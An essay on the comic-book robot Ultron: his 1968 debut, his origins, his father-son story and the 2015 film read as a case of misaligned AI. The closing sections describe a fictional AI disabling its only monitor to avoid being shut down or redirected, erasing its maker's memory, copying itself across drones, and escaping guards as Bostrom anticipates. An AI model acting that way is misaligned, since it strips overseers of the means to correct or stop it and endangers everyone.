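# Ultron in Avengers #54–55 (1968): the robot that turns on its maker, and what it says about AI

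## What happens in Avengers #54 and #55, and how they were made

Ultron is a robot villain in Marvel's superhero comics. The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema introduced him in *The Avengers* #54 and #55, cover-dated July and August 1968. In these issues he leads a gang of criminals, captures the Avengers and tries to blackmail New York with a hydrogen bomb. Readers learned only in #58, dated November, that one of the Avengers, the scientist Hank Pym, had built him. That disclosure made him a creation at war with his creator, and probably set him apart from many other masked schemers. People still bring him up in arguments about artificial intelligence, more so since the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) gave him a much larger audience.

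The key term in those arguments is "misaligned AI", meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The term excludes machines that merely break down and machines that faithfully carry out a malicious owner's wishes. Readers in the summer of 1968 could not tell whether Ultron fitted the description, because Thomas had not yet revealed who made him or why.

The Avengers are a team of heroes whose membership changes often. Captain America, Iron Man and Thor, familiar from the films, are missing from the 1968 line-up because an editorial order kept Thomas from using them as regular members, according to 50 Year Old Comics' *Avengers #58 (November, 1968)* (2018). The remaining four are Pym, who can grow to giant size and at this point goes by the name Goliath; Janet Van Dyne, the Wasp, who shrinks and flies; Hawkeye, an archer; and the Black Panther, from the African kingdom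 of Wakanda. Edwin Jarvis, a butler employed by Tony Stark (Iron Man), looks after their New York mansion. Before this story, Jarvis was a near-faceless functionary who could be absent from the series for months, as the Marvel editor Tom Brevoort recalls in *BHOC Marvel Triple Action 47* (2024).

### Avengers #54

Thomas opens with the Black Panther testing the mansion's new defences, which Pym has installed because villains have been breaking in. The defences work, and Pym explains them to Jarvis, who slips off to make a telephone call and then takes the subway to a run-down part of the city. Peron notes in a scene-by-scene summary, *Avengers #54*, that the Wasp happens to walk with Jarvis as far as the station, which makes him nervous.

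Under a condemned building, Jarvis meets the Masters of Evil, a team of villains with grudges against the Avengers. An earlier version of the team had fought the Avengers and lost. The new team's five members are Klaw, whose body is made of solid sound and who wants revenge on the Black Panther; the Radioactive Man, who was on the first team; the Melter; Whirlwind, who has been working undercover as the Wasp's chauffeur; and the Black Knight. Their leader hides under a robe and hood and calls himself the Crimson Cowl. Jarvis gives him the plans of the new defences in return for a promise of money to treat his sick mother. Instead of paying, the Cowl knocks him out with gas. Brevoort thinks Buscema drew the scene as an execution, even though the Comics Code, the industry's own censorship rules, would not have allowed a real one.

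One of the five, the Black Knight, is only posing as a villain. He is Dane Whitman, whose uncle, the original Black Knight, was a criminal and is now dead. Whitman joined as a spy when the Cowl invited him. He flies to the mansion on his winged horse to raise the alarm, but the Cowl has suspected him from the start, and the other four are waiting. They beat him unconscious and go in after the Avengers.

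The Melter brings some equipment down on Hawkeye's head. Whirlwind catches the Black Panther in the garage, and Klaw slams a door in the Wasp's face as she tries to fly through it. Dr. K's Waiting Room's *Back Issues [A-Day]* complains that the villains barely need the plans after all the trouble over them, since Whirlwind comes in through a window and the Melter melts a hole in a wall. That is fair, except in Pym's case. The Radioactive Man lures him towards one of the mansion's security devices, which the villains have reset to work against the Avengers, and it holds him fast. Pym's first defeat in the Ultron story therefore comes from his own defences, though Thomas may have meant nothing by it.

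On the last page, the Masters report their success to the Cowl. A second hooded figure walks in and pulls the hood off the first, uncovering a motionless, seated robot. This is the first time anyone sees Ultron's face, but the scene uses him as a prop for unmasking the second figure, who takes off his own hood and turns out to be Jarvis.

### Avengers #55

The villains carry their prisoners to the Cowl's hideout, where the Cowl is wearing his hood again for no obvious reason. Goliath breaks loose and attacks Klaw, and the Cowl subdues him with gas. The Cowl then scolds Klaw for carelessness. Klaw loses his temper and fires his sonic weapon at the Cowl, but it has no effect, and Klaw ends up begging for his life. By now readers have reason to wonder whether the Cowl is really a middle-aged butler.

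The Cowl plans to seal the Avengers inside a new kind of hydrogen bomb and hold New York to ransom. PopOptiq's *Avengers #55 (1968)* reasonably calls this a predictable Cold War plot. The unmasking is better. When Jarvis appeals to the Cowl's humanity, the Cowl asks, "What makes you think I am human?" He takes off his hood, revealing the robot from the previous issue, and gives his name as Ultron-5, the Living Automaton. He has used Jarvis to deceive both the Avengers and the Masters. PopOptiq's reviewer thinks he has treated the Masters so badly because he considers himself superior to humans in general, including those on his own side.

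Ultron strikes Jarvis down and orders the Melter to get rid of the body, but Jarvis is alive and runs. The Melter buries him in rubble. He crawls out and reaches the Black Knight, who rides to the hideout and blows a hole in the side of the bomb with his lance. The Avengers climb out and win the fight, but Ultron and Whirlwind get away. In *Ultron Retrospective Part 1*, Clough finds it strange that so menacing a villain ducks out of the final battle. The Avengers forgive Jarvis and give him his job back, but they still don't know who Ultron is or why he wants to kill them.

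Neither issue names Ultron's maker. The closest thing to a clue comes as the villains lower Goliath into the bomb, when the Cowl demands quiet because he wants to "contemplate the moment...for reasons of my own." In August 1968, readers would have taken the line as ordinary villainous relish, but those who return to it after #58 know that Goliath built him.

Jarvis's part in the story has bothered people ever since. Thomas gave him only one motive, money, and Clough asks why he didn't go to Tony Stark. Much later, in #280, the writer Bob Harras gave Jarvis a better excuse by revealing that Ultron had hypnotised him into the betrayal. This is a retcon, a later story that changes or adds to what an earlier one established. Peerless Power's *Wherein Lies My Duty* (2016) explains that Harras needed the retcon because his issue was about Jarvis's sense of duty, and a butler who had once sold out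 his employers was an awkward hero for it.

The difference between the original and the retcon is a little unclear, because several readers already find some mind control in the 1968 pages. Brevoort says Ultron mesmerised Jarvis into the false unmasking, and PopOptiq describes Buscema drawing Jarvis as he comes out of a hypnotised state. Both could be right even if Harras's version wasn't there from the start. A trance would explain why a butler posed as a master criminal at the end of #54, and the sale of the plans would still be his own doing. Jarvis certainly talks about it that way afterwards. He tells the Avengers about his mother and, according to Earth's Mightiest Blog's *Avengers #54-55 (1968)*, pleads that he knew they would beat the Masters, an excuse he would hardly need if he had acted under hypnosis.

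### The people and the robot they borrowed

Thomas had been writing *The Avengers* since #35, when Stan Lee, Marvel's editor and the series' first writer, passed it to him. Buscema drew his first issue, #41, in 1967. Thomas usually sent Buscema a written synopsis, Buscema drew the whole issue from it in pencil, and Thomas wrote dialogue to fit the finished pages. An inker then went over the pencils.

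Sources disagree about who inked #54. Headhunter's Holosuite's *Avengers 54* credits George Klein with both the cover and the story. The Grand Comics Database, as reproduced in Heritage Auctions' *The Avengers #54 Rocky Mountain pedigree (Marvel, 1968)*, credits Klein with the cover and George Tuska with the story. VCU Libraries' *Avengers* also lists Tuska, and Thomas has said that Klein took over as inker with #55. Tuska almost certainly inked the story, and Klein's work on the cover probably explains the confusion.

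Ultron's face came from an older comic. Thomas told the magazine *Back Issue* in 2010 that he had based the character on a robot villain from *Captain Video*, a comic spun off from an early science fiction television series. He remembered the robot's name as Mechano. Steve Carper, wary of a forty-year-old memory, looked for the robot and reported in *Black Gate*'s *The Secret Origin of Ultron* that it was Makino, from *Captain Video* #3 (June 1951).

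In Makino's story, somebody is killing famous scientists. Captain Video visits a dying professor's remote laboratory, where a figure with a bandaged face turns out to be the robot. Makino escapes and keeps hunting down the greatest scientists, testing each one's intellect and killing those who cannot answer his questions. Captain Video's ray gun has no effect on Makino's indestructible alloy, so he challenges the robot to a duel of wits and asks him about human emotions. Makino cannot answer, and he crumbles at the thought of defeat.

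Carper sees a definite resemblance in the faces. So does Rip Jagger's Dojo's *The Secret Origin Of Ultron!* (2013), which points to the toothy mouth, and Thomas has said he liked Makino's malicious smile. The likeness seems limited to the head, the only part of the design that 50 Year Old Comics' *Avengers #68 (September, 1969)* (2019) traces to Makino. It is unclear whether Buscema worked from a picture of Makino. In *Back Issue*, Thomas inferred from the resemblance that he had: "I must've sent a picture of him to John." When Thomas asked him directly, Buscema did not remember, although a copy of the page seemed familiar.

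The plots are similar too. Makino hides his metal face under bandages, and Ultron hides his under a hood. Each is unharmed by a weapon that should have stopped him, and each is vain about his superiority to humans. Most important for what came later, Makino has destroyed his creator and dreams of ruling mankind, according to Rip Jagger's Dojo. The rebellious creation was therefore already in Thomas's source material.

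Thomas's Ultron differs from Makino in several ways. Makino kills scientists as a class, and his creator is just one of the dead. Ultron's creator is alive, is one of the heroes, and stands in the same room as the robot without recognizing him. Thomas also gave Ultron human accomplices to bully and a number after his name. Makino's defeat is final, but Ultron escapes after his first defeat, which leaves an open question that a monthly series can draw on for some time.

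Thomas often borrowed like this. For a later version of Ultron, he gave the artist Sal Buscema, John's brother, a robot from a 1955 comic as a reference. The Vision, the artificial man Ultron builds in #57 to destroy the Avengers, shares his name with a 1940s hero by Jack Kirby. Even so, in Looper's *How Legendary Writer-Editor Roy Thomas Is Preserving The History Of Marvel Comics*, Thomas names the introduction of Ultron and the Vision as the 1960s story that makes him proudest.

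### The name

There are two accounts of where the name "Ultron" came from. Thomas told *The Hollywood Reporter* in 2015 that he found naming characters difficult, that he liked the ending "-tron", and that an earlier group of robots called the Ultroids led him to the full name. Black Gate traces the name instead to "Armageddon 2419 A.D.", the Philip Nowlan story that introduced the hero later known as Buck Rogers. In that story, "ultron" is a fictional metal that is invisible, very dense, and a perfect conductor of light, heat and electricity.

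Carper calls the source easy to guess, but he offers no statement from Thomas to support his guess. The word matches exactly, and Thomas was just the kind of reader who might have come across it, though an invisible metal is not an obvious thing to name a robot after. Thomas's own account is first-hand and connects one robot name with another, but he gave it 47 years after the event and misremembered Makino as Mechano. Although neither account is certain, Thomas's is better supported. The two may also be compatible, since a writer can pick up a word in his youth and later believe that he built it from parts.

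### When Pym became the maker

When Thomas wrote these two issues, he may not yet have been telling a story about a creation and its creator. He raised the question himself in *An Avengers Interview--Sort Of--with John Buscema*, a conversation recorded not long before Buscema's death, saying he could not recall whether the seated figure was always going to be Ultron or "started out just as the robot."

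Buscema could not help. He told Thomas that he had never read a comic book in all his years in the business, and he asked "He's still around?" when he heard that Ultron was easily the most popular villain the two of them had created.

If the figure started out as just a robot, then in #54 it was a dummy, there so that Jarvis could pull the hood off it, and Thomas found his real villain only when he wrote the next issue. In that case he cannot have had a vengeful creation of Pym's in mind when he plotted #54. Even if he planned the double unmasking from the beginning, he may not yet have decided who built the robot, because he could have made it the true Cowl without settling its origin.

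The best evidence for an early plan is the Cowl's wish to savour the moment as Goliath goes into the bomb. It is decent evidence, but Thomas wrote his dialogue after the drawings were done, and he was good at making late additions look planned. Many readers thought the Shelley poem on the last page of #57 was part of the original design, but Thomas told Buscema that he thought of it only when he saw the finished art. The phrase "reasons of my own" also leaves a writer largely free to decide the reasons later. The "5" in the robot's name suggests a past too, but not a particular one. Makino had already killed his maker, so the idea was available from the start.

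But Pym looks straight at Ultron in #55 and does not recognise him, which Dr. K's Waiting Room counts among the story's weaknesses. Thomas had to explain this in #58 by having the robot wipe Pym's memory. He may have planned that all along, or he may equally have added it later to fix the problem. Most likely, though this is not certain, Thomas knew the robot had a private grudge by the time he wrote the dialogue for #55, and settled on Pym as its object at some point between then and #58.

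## Ultron as a story about a father and his child

Once Thomas had settled on Pym as the maker, Ultron's story needed very little technology. A son attacks his father minutes after birth, drives him out of his own house and grows up in secret. Later he has a son, who turns on him. The same plot would work with human characters, though it would unfold more slowly. Without the family, Ultron is a metal man with a bomb and a grudge, which is roughly how readers knew him in #55. On this view, the story is about the son's hatred, and he has a metal body so that he can act on it as a newborn.

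### The birth in #58

Ultron appears in #58, "Even an Android Can Cry", only in flashbacks. The Avengers have met to decide whether to admit the Vision, who does not know what he is. He recalls waking in Ultron's laboratory with questions about why he was alive. Ultron told him that such nonsense was for humans, tested his powers, and raved about destroying "the one I hate most." The Vision reminds Pym of an artificial man that Pym once tried to build, and Pym cannot remember why he stopped.

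According to Clough's *Ultron Retrospective Part 2*, the team then goes to Pym's country house to find out. The windows are boarded up and the equipment is dusty, and Pym has no idea why. He switches on an "electronic memory bank", which restores his lost memories. He had been tinkering with a robot, and it began to talk before he could activate it. At first it talked like an infant, but its speech matured rapidly, and it started firing shocks at him. Pym realised that the robot took him for its father and meant to kill him. "It's like a living, mechanized Oedipus complex!" he said. The robot stunned him almost unconscious, then hypnotised him into leaving the house for good and forgetting that the robot existed. Alone in the laboratory, Ultron-1 began redesigning himself, and did not challenge the Avengers until he was Ultron-5.

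Pym and the robot do not quarrel between the first words and the first shock. Pym has not given the robot an order, refused it anything or threatened to switch it off. He has had too little time to have been a bad father, and it is the robot that makes him desert the house.

The comparison with Freud holds only in part. In Freud's theory, a small boy desires his mother, sees his father as a rival and wants him out of the way. The boy normally gives this up after a few years, partly from fear, and comes to model himself on his father. The robot also wants to be rid of its father, but there is no mother for them to compete over. 50 Year Old Comics points out that the sexual half of the theory is missing and adds, "But don't worry, Junior will get there eventually!" The timing is wrong as well, since Freud's boy needs several years of family life to reach this state. In the 1968 story, then,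 the "Oedipus complex" that Pym diagnoses while under fire means little more than wanting to kill one's father.

The Greek legend fits better, though with the roles reversed. Oedipus kills his father without recognising him, whereas Ultron knows who his father is and Pym has forgotten him. Oedipus was also cast out by his father as a baby, but in #58 it is the infant Ultron who casts out Pym. Thomas probably did not work all this out, because he needed the lost memory anyway to explain why Pym had not recognised Ultron in #55. Even so, it makes the earlier issue much nastier to reread. According to 50 Year Old Comics, Thomas was almost certainly already thinking of the stories he could tell with a hero as Ultron's maker.

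### The Vision turns on Ultron

Readers saw the Vision turn on his maker, Ultron, before they learned that Ultron had turned on his own maker, Pym. The Vision rebels in #57, which Marvel published on 8 August 1968, and Pym remembers Ultron's rebellion in #58, published on 10 September.

In #57, the Vision attacks the Wasp in her apartment and collapses with a headache. Pym examines him and finds that his body is human in every respect except its synthetic organs. The Vision wakes, tells the Avengers that his task is to destroy them, attacks, and suddenly stops. When Hawkeye asks who he is, he remembers Ultron, loses any wish to fight and offers to lead the team to him.

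Ultron has planned for this. If the Vision could not kill the Avengers, he was to bring them back to the lair, where the walls now begin to close in on them. In rebelling for the first time, the Vision has therefore also obeyed Ultron. Clough finds the scheme hard to explain. The Vision's next act is more clearly his own choice. He makes himself intangible, slips out of the trap and goes looking for Ultron, who throws him into a pit of acid. The Vision survives by turning intangible again and demands to know why he has emotions and human thoughts. Ultron taunts him and leaps at him, but the Vision lets him pass through, and Ultron hits the wall and explodes.

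The Vision also turns on his maker, but he has a much clearer reason. Ultron ordered him to kill strangers, and after meeting them he found that he didn't want to. Ultron had no such grounds for turning on Pym. If #57 is a story about a son who breaks with a violent father, it is a fairly ordinary one, and it makes the scene in #58 look stranger.

Part of the family tree also came about by accident. According to 50 Year Old Comics, Stan Lee had told Thomas to add a new Avenger and insisted on an android, for reasons Thomas says he has never learned. Thomas had wanted to revive a hero from the 1940s. An android needs a builder, and Thomas already had Ultron, who might plausibly build one. He may have seen the father-and-son parallel at once, or only after he had put the two characters together.

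The last page of #57 shifts the focus away from the family. The Avengers search the wreckage and find that Ultron's head is missing. A child finds it, plays with it, kicks it around and finally disconnects its electrodes, while the captions reproduce Percy Bysshe Shelley's "Ozymandias". In the poem, a traveller describes a king's broken statue in a desert, with a boast about his works still legible on the pedestal and nothing else left standing. Although a child playing with a murderous son's head is a fitting enough end for a family story, the poem is about the vanity of power and makes Ultron a fallen tyrant, a part that any defeated conqueror could have played. Ultron was also back by #66, which weakens the poem's moral.

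### A bride, a good son and a confession

Ultron's story lacked the mother of Freud's Oedipus complex until #162 (August 1977), by the writer Jim Shooter and the artist George Pérez. In that issue Ultron, by now Ultron-8, builds himself a robot bride and names her Jocasta, after the mother whom Oedipus marries. He models her mind on the Wasp's and brainwashes Pym into transferring the Wasp's life force into the metal body. Pym would be killing his own wife so that his son could marry a copy of her. When Jocasta realises that the Wasp must die for her to live, she calls the Avengers. Ultron later revives her, and she betrays him again.

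Clough credits Shooter with greatly expanding the Oedipus theme, which after 1977 was clearly more than a passing joke of Pym's. Calling the Wasp Ultron's mother is still a stretch, because she had no part in building him and married Pym only after the events of #58. Shooter seems to have taken Thomas's label and written the plot it implied.

The most tender of the family stories ran in *West Coast Avengers* in 1986. Ultron-12 begins as an ally of the villain Grim Reaper but gradually forms a bond with Pym, whom he regards as his father. When a rebuilt Ultron-11 comes after them, the two fight and destroy him with help from the hero Wonder Man. Ultron-12, already failing, tells Pym as he shuts down that he was glad to help save him. This story is the best evidence in the comics that Ultron did not have to hate Pym. It is less clear why the twelfth version reconciled with him when the earlier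 ones had not.

A later retcon supplied a possible reason for the hatred by making Pym's mind the model for Ultron's. Sources disagree about when it appeared. Marvel's website places it in #58. TV Tropes' *Comic Book / Ultron* places it in Kurt Busiek's run, about thirty years later, and Comics Price Guide likewise says Pym was "forced to admit much later" that he had used his own brain patterns.

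The later date is much more likely. Clough's synopsis of #58 and the long account at 50 Year Old Comics both mention Wonder Man's brain patterns but not Pym's. Pym had kept a recording of the mind of Wonder Man, whom the Avengers believed dead, and in #58 he finds that Ultron has stolen it and used it for the Vision. Marvel's page probably adds a detail from a later story to the original, which is an easy mistake to make because the original already includes a recorded mind.

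Busiek's story is most likely "Ultron Unlimited", in the third series of *The Avengers*. The synopsis *Avengers (3rd series) #20* dates its second part to September 1999. The chapter containing the confession is harder to identify, but the retcon dates from 1999 rather than 1968. The plot suits the retcon. Ultron has slaughtered the population of Slorenia, a country he plans to repopulate with a new race of robots. According to Peron's summary, *Avengers (vol. 3) #21*, he kidnaps his "family" so that he can base the robots' personalities on their minds. The captives are Pym, the Wasp, the Vision, Wonder Man, the Scarlet Witch (formerly the Vision's wife) and the Grim Reaper, who asks why he is there.

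The confession changes what Pym has to feel guilty about. In #58, he made a robot that turned murderous through no identifiable choice of his, then lost the memory that might have let him warn people. After the retcon, he had chosen the template and apparently kept quiet about it, and Ultron's hatred might be Pym's own.

The graphic novel *Rage of Ultron* (2015) takes the father-son relationship to its extreme when Ultron and Pym accidentally merge into a single being. Pym's loathing of his own human weakness leads him to accept his new state. The hero Starfox, who can make people feel love, then forces the merged being to love itself. Pym comes to terms with his flaws, but Ultron breaks down and flees into space, taking Pym with him. Marvel describes the pair as having a "bitter and twisted father-son dynamic", but by this point they are scarcely two people. Since the son is a copy of his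 father, the story begins to look more like a man's conflict with himself than a conflict between father and son.

### Would a better upbringing have helped?

If Ultron is a child, who should have brought him up? The neuroscientist Dwayne Godwin asked a version of this question about real AI in *Building Ultron* (2015), written for the BrainFacts website when the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* came out. Godwin contrasts the film's Ultron, who goes wrong almost at once, with the Vision, who does not. The Vision descends from JARVIS, Tony Stark's AI assistant, whose ethics, in Godwin's account, had developed over many years, much as a human brain learns. Godwin suggests that part of the answer to dangerous AI may lie less in built-in laws than in the old advice to "raise your children well." AIs that people had "raised" might still outgrow them and move on, but would be less likely to hate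 them.

Godwin offers this as a clue and qualifies it with "maybe." The caution is warranted because the evidence is the plot of a film, and the film's Vision comes partly from Ultron as well as from JARVIS.

The comics give the idea mixed support. Ultron-1 had no upbringing, but his whole childhood lasted only a few minutes, so there was no time to raise him well. He was already attacking while his speech was still maturing, so any good influence would have had to reach him before he woke. The Vision fits the idea less well, because he turned out kind despite a dreadful upbringing. His father woke him, told him he was a slave, mocked his questions and sent him out to kill. The Avengers' kindness can't have been the cause, because he had already changed sides when they voted to admit him and he turned away and wept.

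One could reasonably defend Godwin by replying that the Vision carried the brain patterns of Wonder Man, a grown man whom somebody had brought up. But by the same reasoning Ultron should have behaved like Pym, whose patterns he carried in the 1999 account, and Pym, for all his troubles, did not try to murder people he had just met. TV Tropes says that the copy "came out wrong" and that the same technology later made the Vision. If so, the faulty copying explains Ultron's hatred, and his father's character and conduct explain little of it.

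The whole view of Ultron as a family story has the same difficulty. It explains well why he hates Pym and the people around him, and why he has the odd habit of building himself relatives. It doesn't explain why he hated them from the moment he woke. In a story about a human family, readers would look for something the father had done, but in #58 Pym has done nothing to provoke the hatred. Later writers added a partial explanation, that Ultron inherited Pym's self-loathing, but this still leaves open why a copy of Pym would become murderous at once over feelings that Pym himself had lived with.

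### *VisionQuest*

Terry Matalas's Disney+ series *VisionQuest* retells the family story with most of the relations rearranged. It ran for eight episodes, from 13 October to 10 November 2026. Pym is absent because Ultron has different makers in the films. The Marvel executive Brad Winderbaum described the series as a story of three generations, with Ultron as the grandfather, the Vision as the father, and a teenager named Tommy as the son. He said it would be about whether a man with an abusive father can be a good father.

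The Vision keeps a saved copy of Ultron locked in the attic of an imaginary mansion in his mind. James Spader, who voiced Ultron in the 2015 film and now also plays him in human form, called the relationship "father-son-therapist-psychopath". His Ultron is a bearded man who paints, watches the world on a stack of old televisions and criticises the way the Vision handles Tommy. Some of the criticism is sound, but Ultron has hardly reformed. He tells a bounty hunter where the Vision is and at one point takes over the Vision's body.

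Jocasta changes most. In the 1977 story, Ultron built her, and her mind came from the nearest thing he had to a mother. In the series she is Jo Carrington, a dead scientist whose husband, Virgil Horton, has moved her mind into an artificial body. Ultron meets her as an equal and falls in love, so the Oedipal motive is almost or entirely gone. Spader plays both Horton and Ultron in human form, and a cut line would have revealed that Horton had worked on the project that created Ultron. Had it stayed, Ultron's killing of Horton in the finale would have been close to killing a father.

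Ultron kills Horton for destroying Jocasta, then turns on humanity. The Vision traps him inside a television sitcom and talks to him about grief until he gives up. Mathai (2026), in *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started In Avengers*, attributes this last rampage to the loss of Jocasta and praises the result as what a shared fictional universe is for. The motive is better than the one in #58 because viewers watch it form. But Ultron had already tried to exterminate humanity in 2015, before he had anyone to grieve for.

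Of the 97 reviews of the series that Rotten Tomatoes counted, 86% were positive, though Metacritic's weighted average was 64 out of 100. Nearly all the critics praised Spader. Ryan (2026), in *'VisionQuest,' Finally, Let's James Spader Cook as Ultron*, thought the show's real purpose was to give him room to perform. Valenzuela (2026), in *'VisionQuest' Review*, admired Spader and Paul Bettany, who plays the Vision, but found the pacing bloated. Ryder (2026) was the harshest, wondering in *VisionQuest Review* whether the show was the "most passionless" of Marvel's series.

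The disagreement over the family story is clearest in The A.V. Club's *Anatomy Of A Finale* (2026), a discussion among four critics. Saloni Gajjar thought it too late to bring Ultron back and saw the ending as one more villain trying to destroy humanity. Danette Chavez had already watched a superpowered being process grief in *WandaVision*, the 2021 series this one follows. Jarrod Jones, who had supported Spader's Ultron since 2015, could not get invested in the Vision's "humanity", "whatever that means for an automaton." William Hughes, who had given the series an A- in October, did not care about the Vision's family or Ultron's redemption, but thought the shared grief gave the two leads something to work with.

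## Ultron as a machine that misreads its task

The family story cannot explain why Ultron wakes up hating people who have done nothing to him. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the writer and director Joss Whedon gave him a task, which he never had in #58. Tony Stark wants a machine that will keep the peace, and Ultron decides that people disturb it. This makes him a fairly good picture of misaligned AI, because he pursues a purpose his makers would have called good in a way they would never have accepted.

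### A new origin

According to GamesRadar+, Whedon suggested Ultron for a second Avengers film before he had agreed to make the first. He could not use Pym, because director Edgar Wright was already developing a film with the character. Whedon also wanted Ultron to be the Avengers' own idea. In We Got This Covered's *Joss Whedon Explains His Changes To Ultron In Avengers*, he says that Stark was the obvious choice, and that a third scientist made no sense when the team also had Bruce Banner, the physicist who turns into the Hulk.

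Early in the film, the Avengers seize a sceptre from a base in Sokovia, a fictional country in Eastern Europe. Stark and Banner discover an AI in its gem and secretly use it to complete Ultron, a global defence programme that Stark had set aside. Stark, who has feared another alien invasion since the first film, tells Banner that he sees "a suit of armor around the world", and Banner replies that it sounds like a cold world. Shmoop, a study-guide website, compares Stark here to Icarus.

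Stark and Banner work for three days, then leave Stark's AI assistant, J.A.R.V.I.S., to finish the job while they go to a party. Ultron wakes with only J.A.R.V.I.S. present and does not know what he is for. According to the Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki, he searches the internet for Stark and the Avengers, then remembers Stark telling Banner that the programme was meant to bring "peace in our time". With that goal in mind he reads about human history, which horrifies him. J.A.R.V.I.S. asks to contact Stark, so Ultron shuts him down. He builds himself a body from spare suit parts and walks in on the party with a group of Stark's droids.

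He later recruits Wanda and Pietro Maximoff, twins with superhuman powers who blame Stark's weapons for their parents' deaths. They leave him when Wanda reads his mind and finds that he means to kill everyone. He plans to lift a large piece of Sokovia's capital into the sky and drop it, so that it hits the Earth like an asteroid.

According to The Numbers, a box office database, the film earned about $1.395 billion worldwide on a production budget of $365 million. Of that, $459 million came from the United States and Canada, including $191 million in the opening weekend. It finished its run as the fifth-highest-grossing film ever. Most people who bring up Ultron in an argument about AI are presumably thinking of this version.

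### Perverse instantiation

The best-known argument for taking the film seriously appeared the year it was released, in Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*. The article draws on Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it.

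Suppose a programmer asks a machine to make a person smile. The programmer has a joke or some good news in mind, but the machine has only a description of the result, a face with the corners of its mouth turned up. The surest way to produce that is to tamper with the facial nerves until the face cannot do anything else. The programmer then changes the goal to making the person happy, and the machine puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of the person's brain. The second goal is much closer to what the programmer wanted, but it fails in the same way, because the machine can use any method that satisfies the goal as stated, including methods nobody forbade because nobody had imagined them.

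"Peace" fails in the same way. Stark means that people should be able to live their lives without alien invasions. But if peace is only the absence of war, human extinction achieves it permanently because nobody is left to fight, while a robot police force can only reduce war. Stark would reject extinction at once, but the goal as stated doesn't rule it out.

Popular Science also mentions two of Bostrom's better-known examples, a machine that converts the solar system into a computer to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and another that turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. In his book, Bostrom gives these cases a separate name, "infrastructure profusion", because the people in them die as a side effect of the machine's use of material. In Ultron's plan the deaths are the solution, so he is closer to the machine with the electrodes.

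Ultron seems to understand Stark perfectly well, so it is a little misleading to say that he misreads his task. "I know you mean well," he tells the Avengers at the party. "You just didn't think it through." Bostrom allows for this in the article, saying that an AI might learn what people value and still be dangerous, because it also has to be built to want to act on those values.

Accounts differ on what the task was. Godwin describes it as a directive to protect the planet. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, the AI in the sceptre already had its own mission to save the planet when Stark and Banner put it into their defence network. If so, Stark's wording hardly matters, and his mistake was to install a mind he knew nothing about. Ultron would still be misaligned, but he would not be a case of perverse instantiation. The scene in which Ultron wakes suggests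 otherwise, because he has no idea what he is for until he remembers Stark's phrase. He also says that he was "designed to save the world", which sounds like a reference to Stark's programme. The film is vague enough to allow either version.

### The two Ultrons compared

| | *The Avengers* #54–58 (1968) | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Task given | None | Peace, through a global defence programme |
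| Checks before activation | None; he speaks before Pym can activate him | None on the finished system; he wakes while his makers are at a party |
| First hostile act | Fires shocks at Pym, then makes him forget | Shuts down J.A.R.V.I.S., then attacks the Avengers |
| Self-improvement | Rebuilds himself from Ultron-1 to Ultron-5 | Builds a series of stronger bodies within days |
| Spread to other bodies | None shown; the Vision has a separate mind | Controls an army of drones, all of them Ultron |
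| Attitude to the maker | Hates Pym as a father | Resents Stark and hates any comparison with him |
| Fate of his own creation | The Vision rebels and joins the Avengers | The Avengers steal the new body, which becomes the Vision |

The main difference from the 2015 film is that Pym never gave the robot a task. He had no instruction to word better, and the comic gives no cause for the robot's hostility. Its Ultron is misaligned only in the weak sense that Pym did not intend to build a murderer. In the film, a viewer can trace the murderous plan to a few words of Stark's and see what was wrong with them. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that when fictional AIs try to take over the world, it is usually a means to some other goal. The 2015 Ultron fits that pattern because he wants humanity gone for the sake of peace, while the 1968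 Ultron wants Pym dead with no further goal.

Badly specified goals are a recognised problem outside fiction. According to a *Quanta Magazine* article, people instructing a machine forget to spell out caveats, and the machine can end up with goals that don't match their real preferences. The article says this became a practical problem far sooner than expected.

The missing checks correspond to testing an AI system before anyone uses it. Stark had built assistants before without trouble, and TV Tropes notes that he skips a debate with his teammates for fear of losing his chance. Bostrom's simplest precautions are to keep a new AI off the internet and away from anything like a robotic arm, but Ultron wakes up with an internet connection, a supply of armoured suits and no guards. Bostrom doubts that such precautions would hold for long anyway, since he expects a superintelligent machine to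 trick its guards into letting it out.

Almost any goal would give a machine a reason to shut down J.A.R.V.I.S., even though doing so looks like ordinary villainy. J.A.R.V.I.S. was the only one watching and was trying to call Stark, who might have switched Ultron off or changed his purpose. Either would have prevented the kind of peace Ultron had in mind. Ultron-1 does something surprisingly similar in the comic when he makes Pym forget that the robot exists, which removes the one person who knew enough to stop him. Thomas may only have been fixing a plot hole, but it is probably the most realistic thing the 1968 robot does.

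Researchers worry about self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself or its successor to be more capable. Each version might be better than the last at designing the next, leaving people less and less time to notice a problem and deal with it. Some critics complained that the film's Ultron turns evil too quickly. The blog Opus replied that his sudden rise reflects real fears about how fast an AI might develop, whether or not Whedon meant it to. Confusing Middle's *Examining the AI Threat in Avengers* (2025) makes a similar point about the several bodies Ultron goes through before the final battle.

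Researchers are mainly concerned about a machine that gets better at thinking, and especially at designing machines. These upgrades match that concern less closely than they seem to, because most of them are to Ultron's body. Zehr (2015), in *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describes each new Ultron as stronger and smarter. But Ultron-6's great advance is a body of adamantium, a nearly unbreakable alloy, and the film's Ultron goes after vibranium, another rare metal.

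Copying is a closer match. The Avengers cannot stop the film's Ultron by destroying his main body, and when Wanda leaves her post to do so, one of his drones sets off the machine that drops the city. In the interview on ComicBookMovie, Whedon says that Ultron would have no reason to talk to his copies "because they're him", which is partly why he added the Maximoffs to the script. This would be a worse problem for anybody fighting a real system of this kind. Human conspirators quarrel and inform on each other, as the Maximoffs in effect do, but identical copies with the same aim might not.

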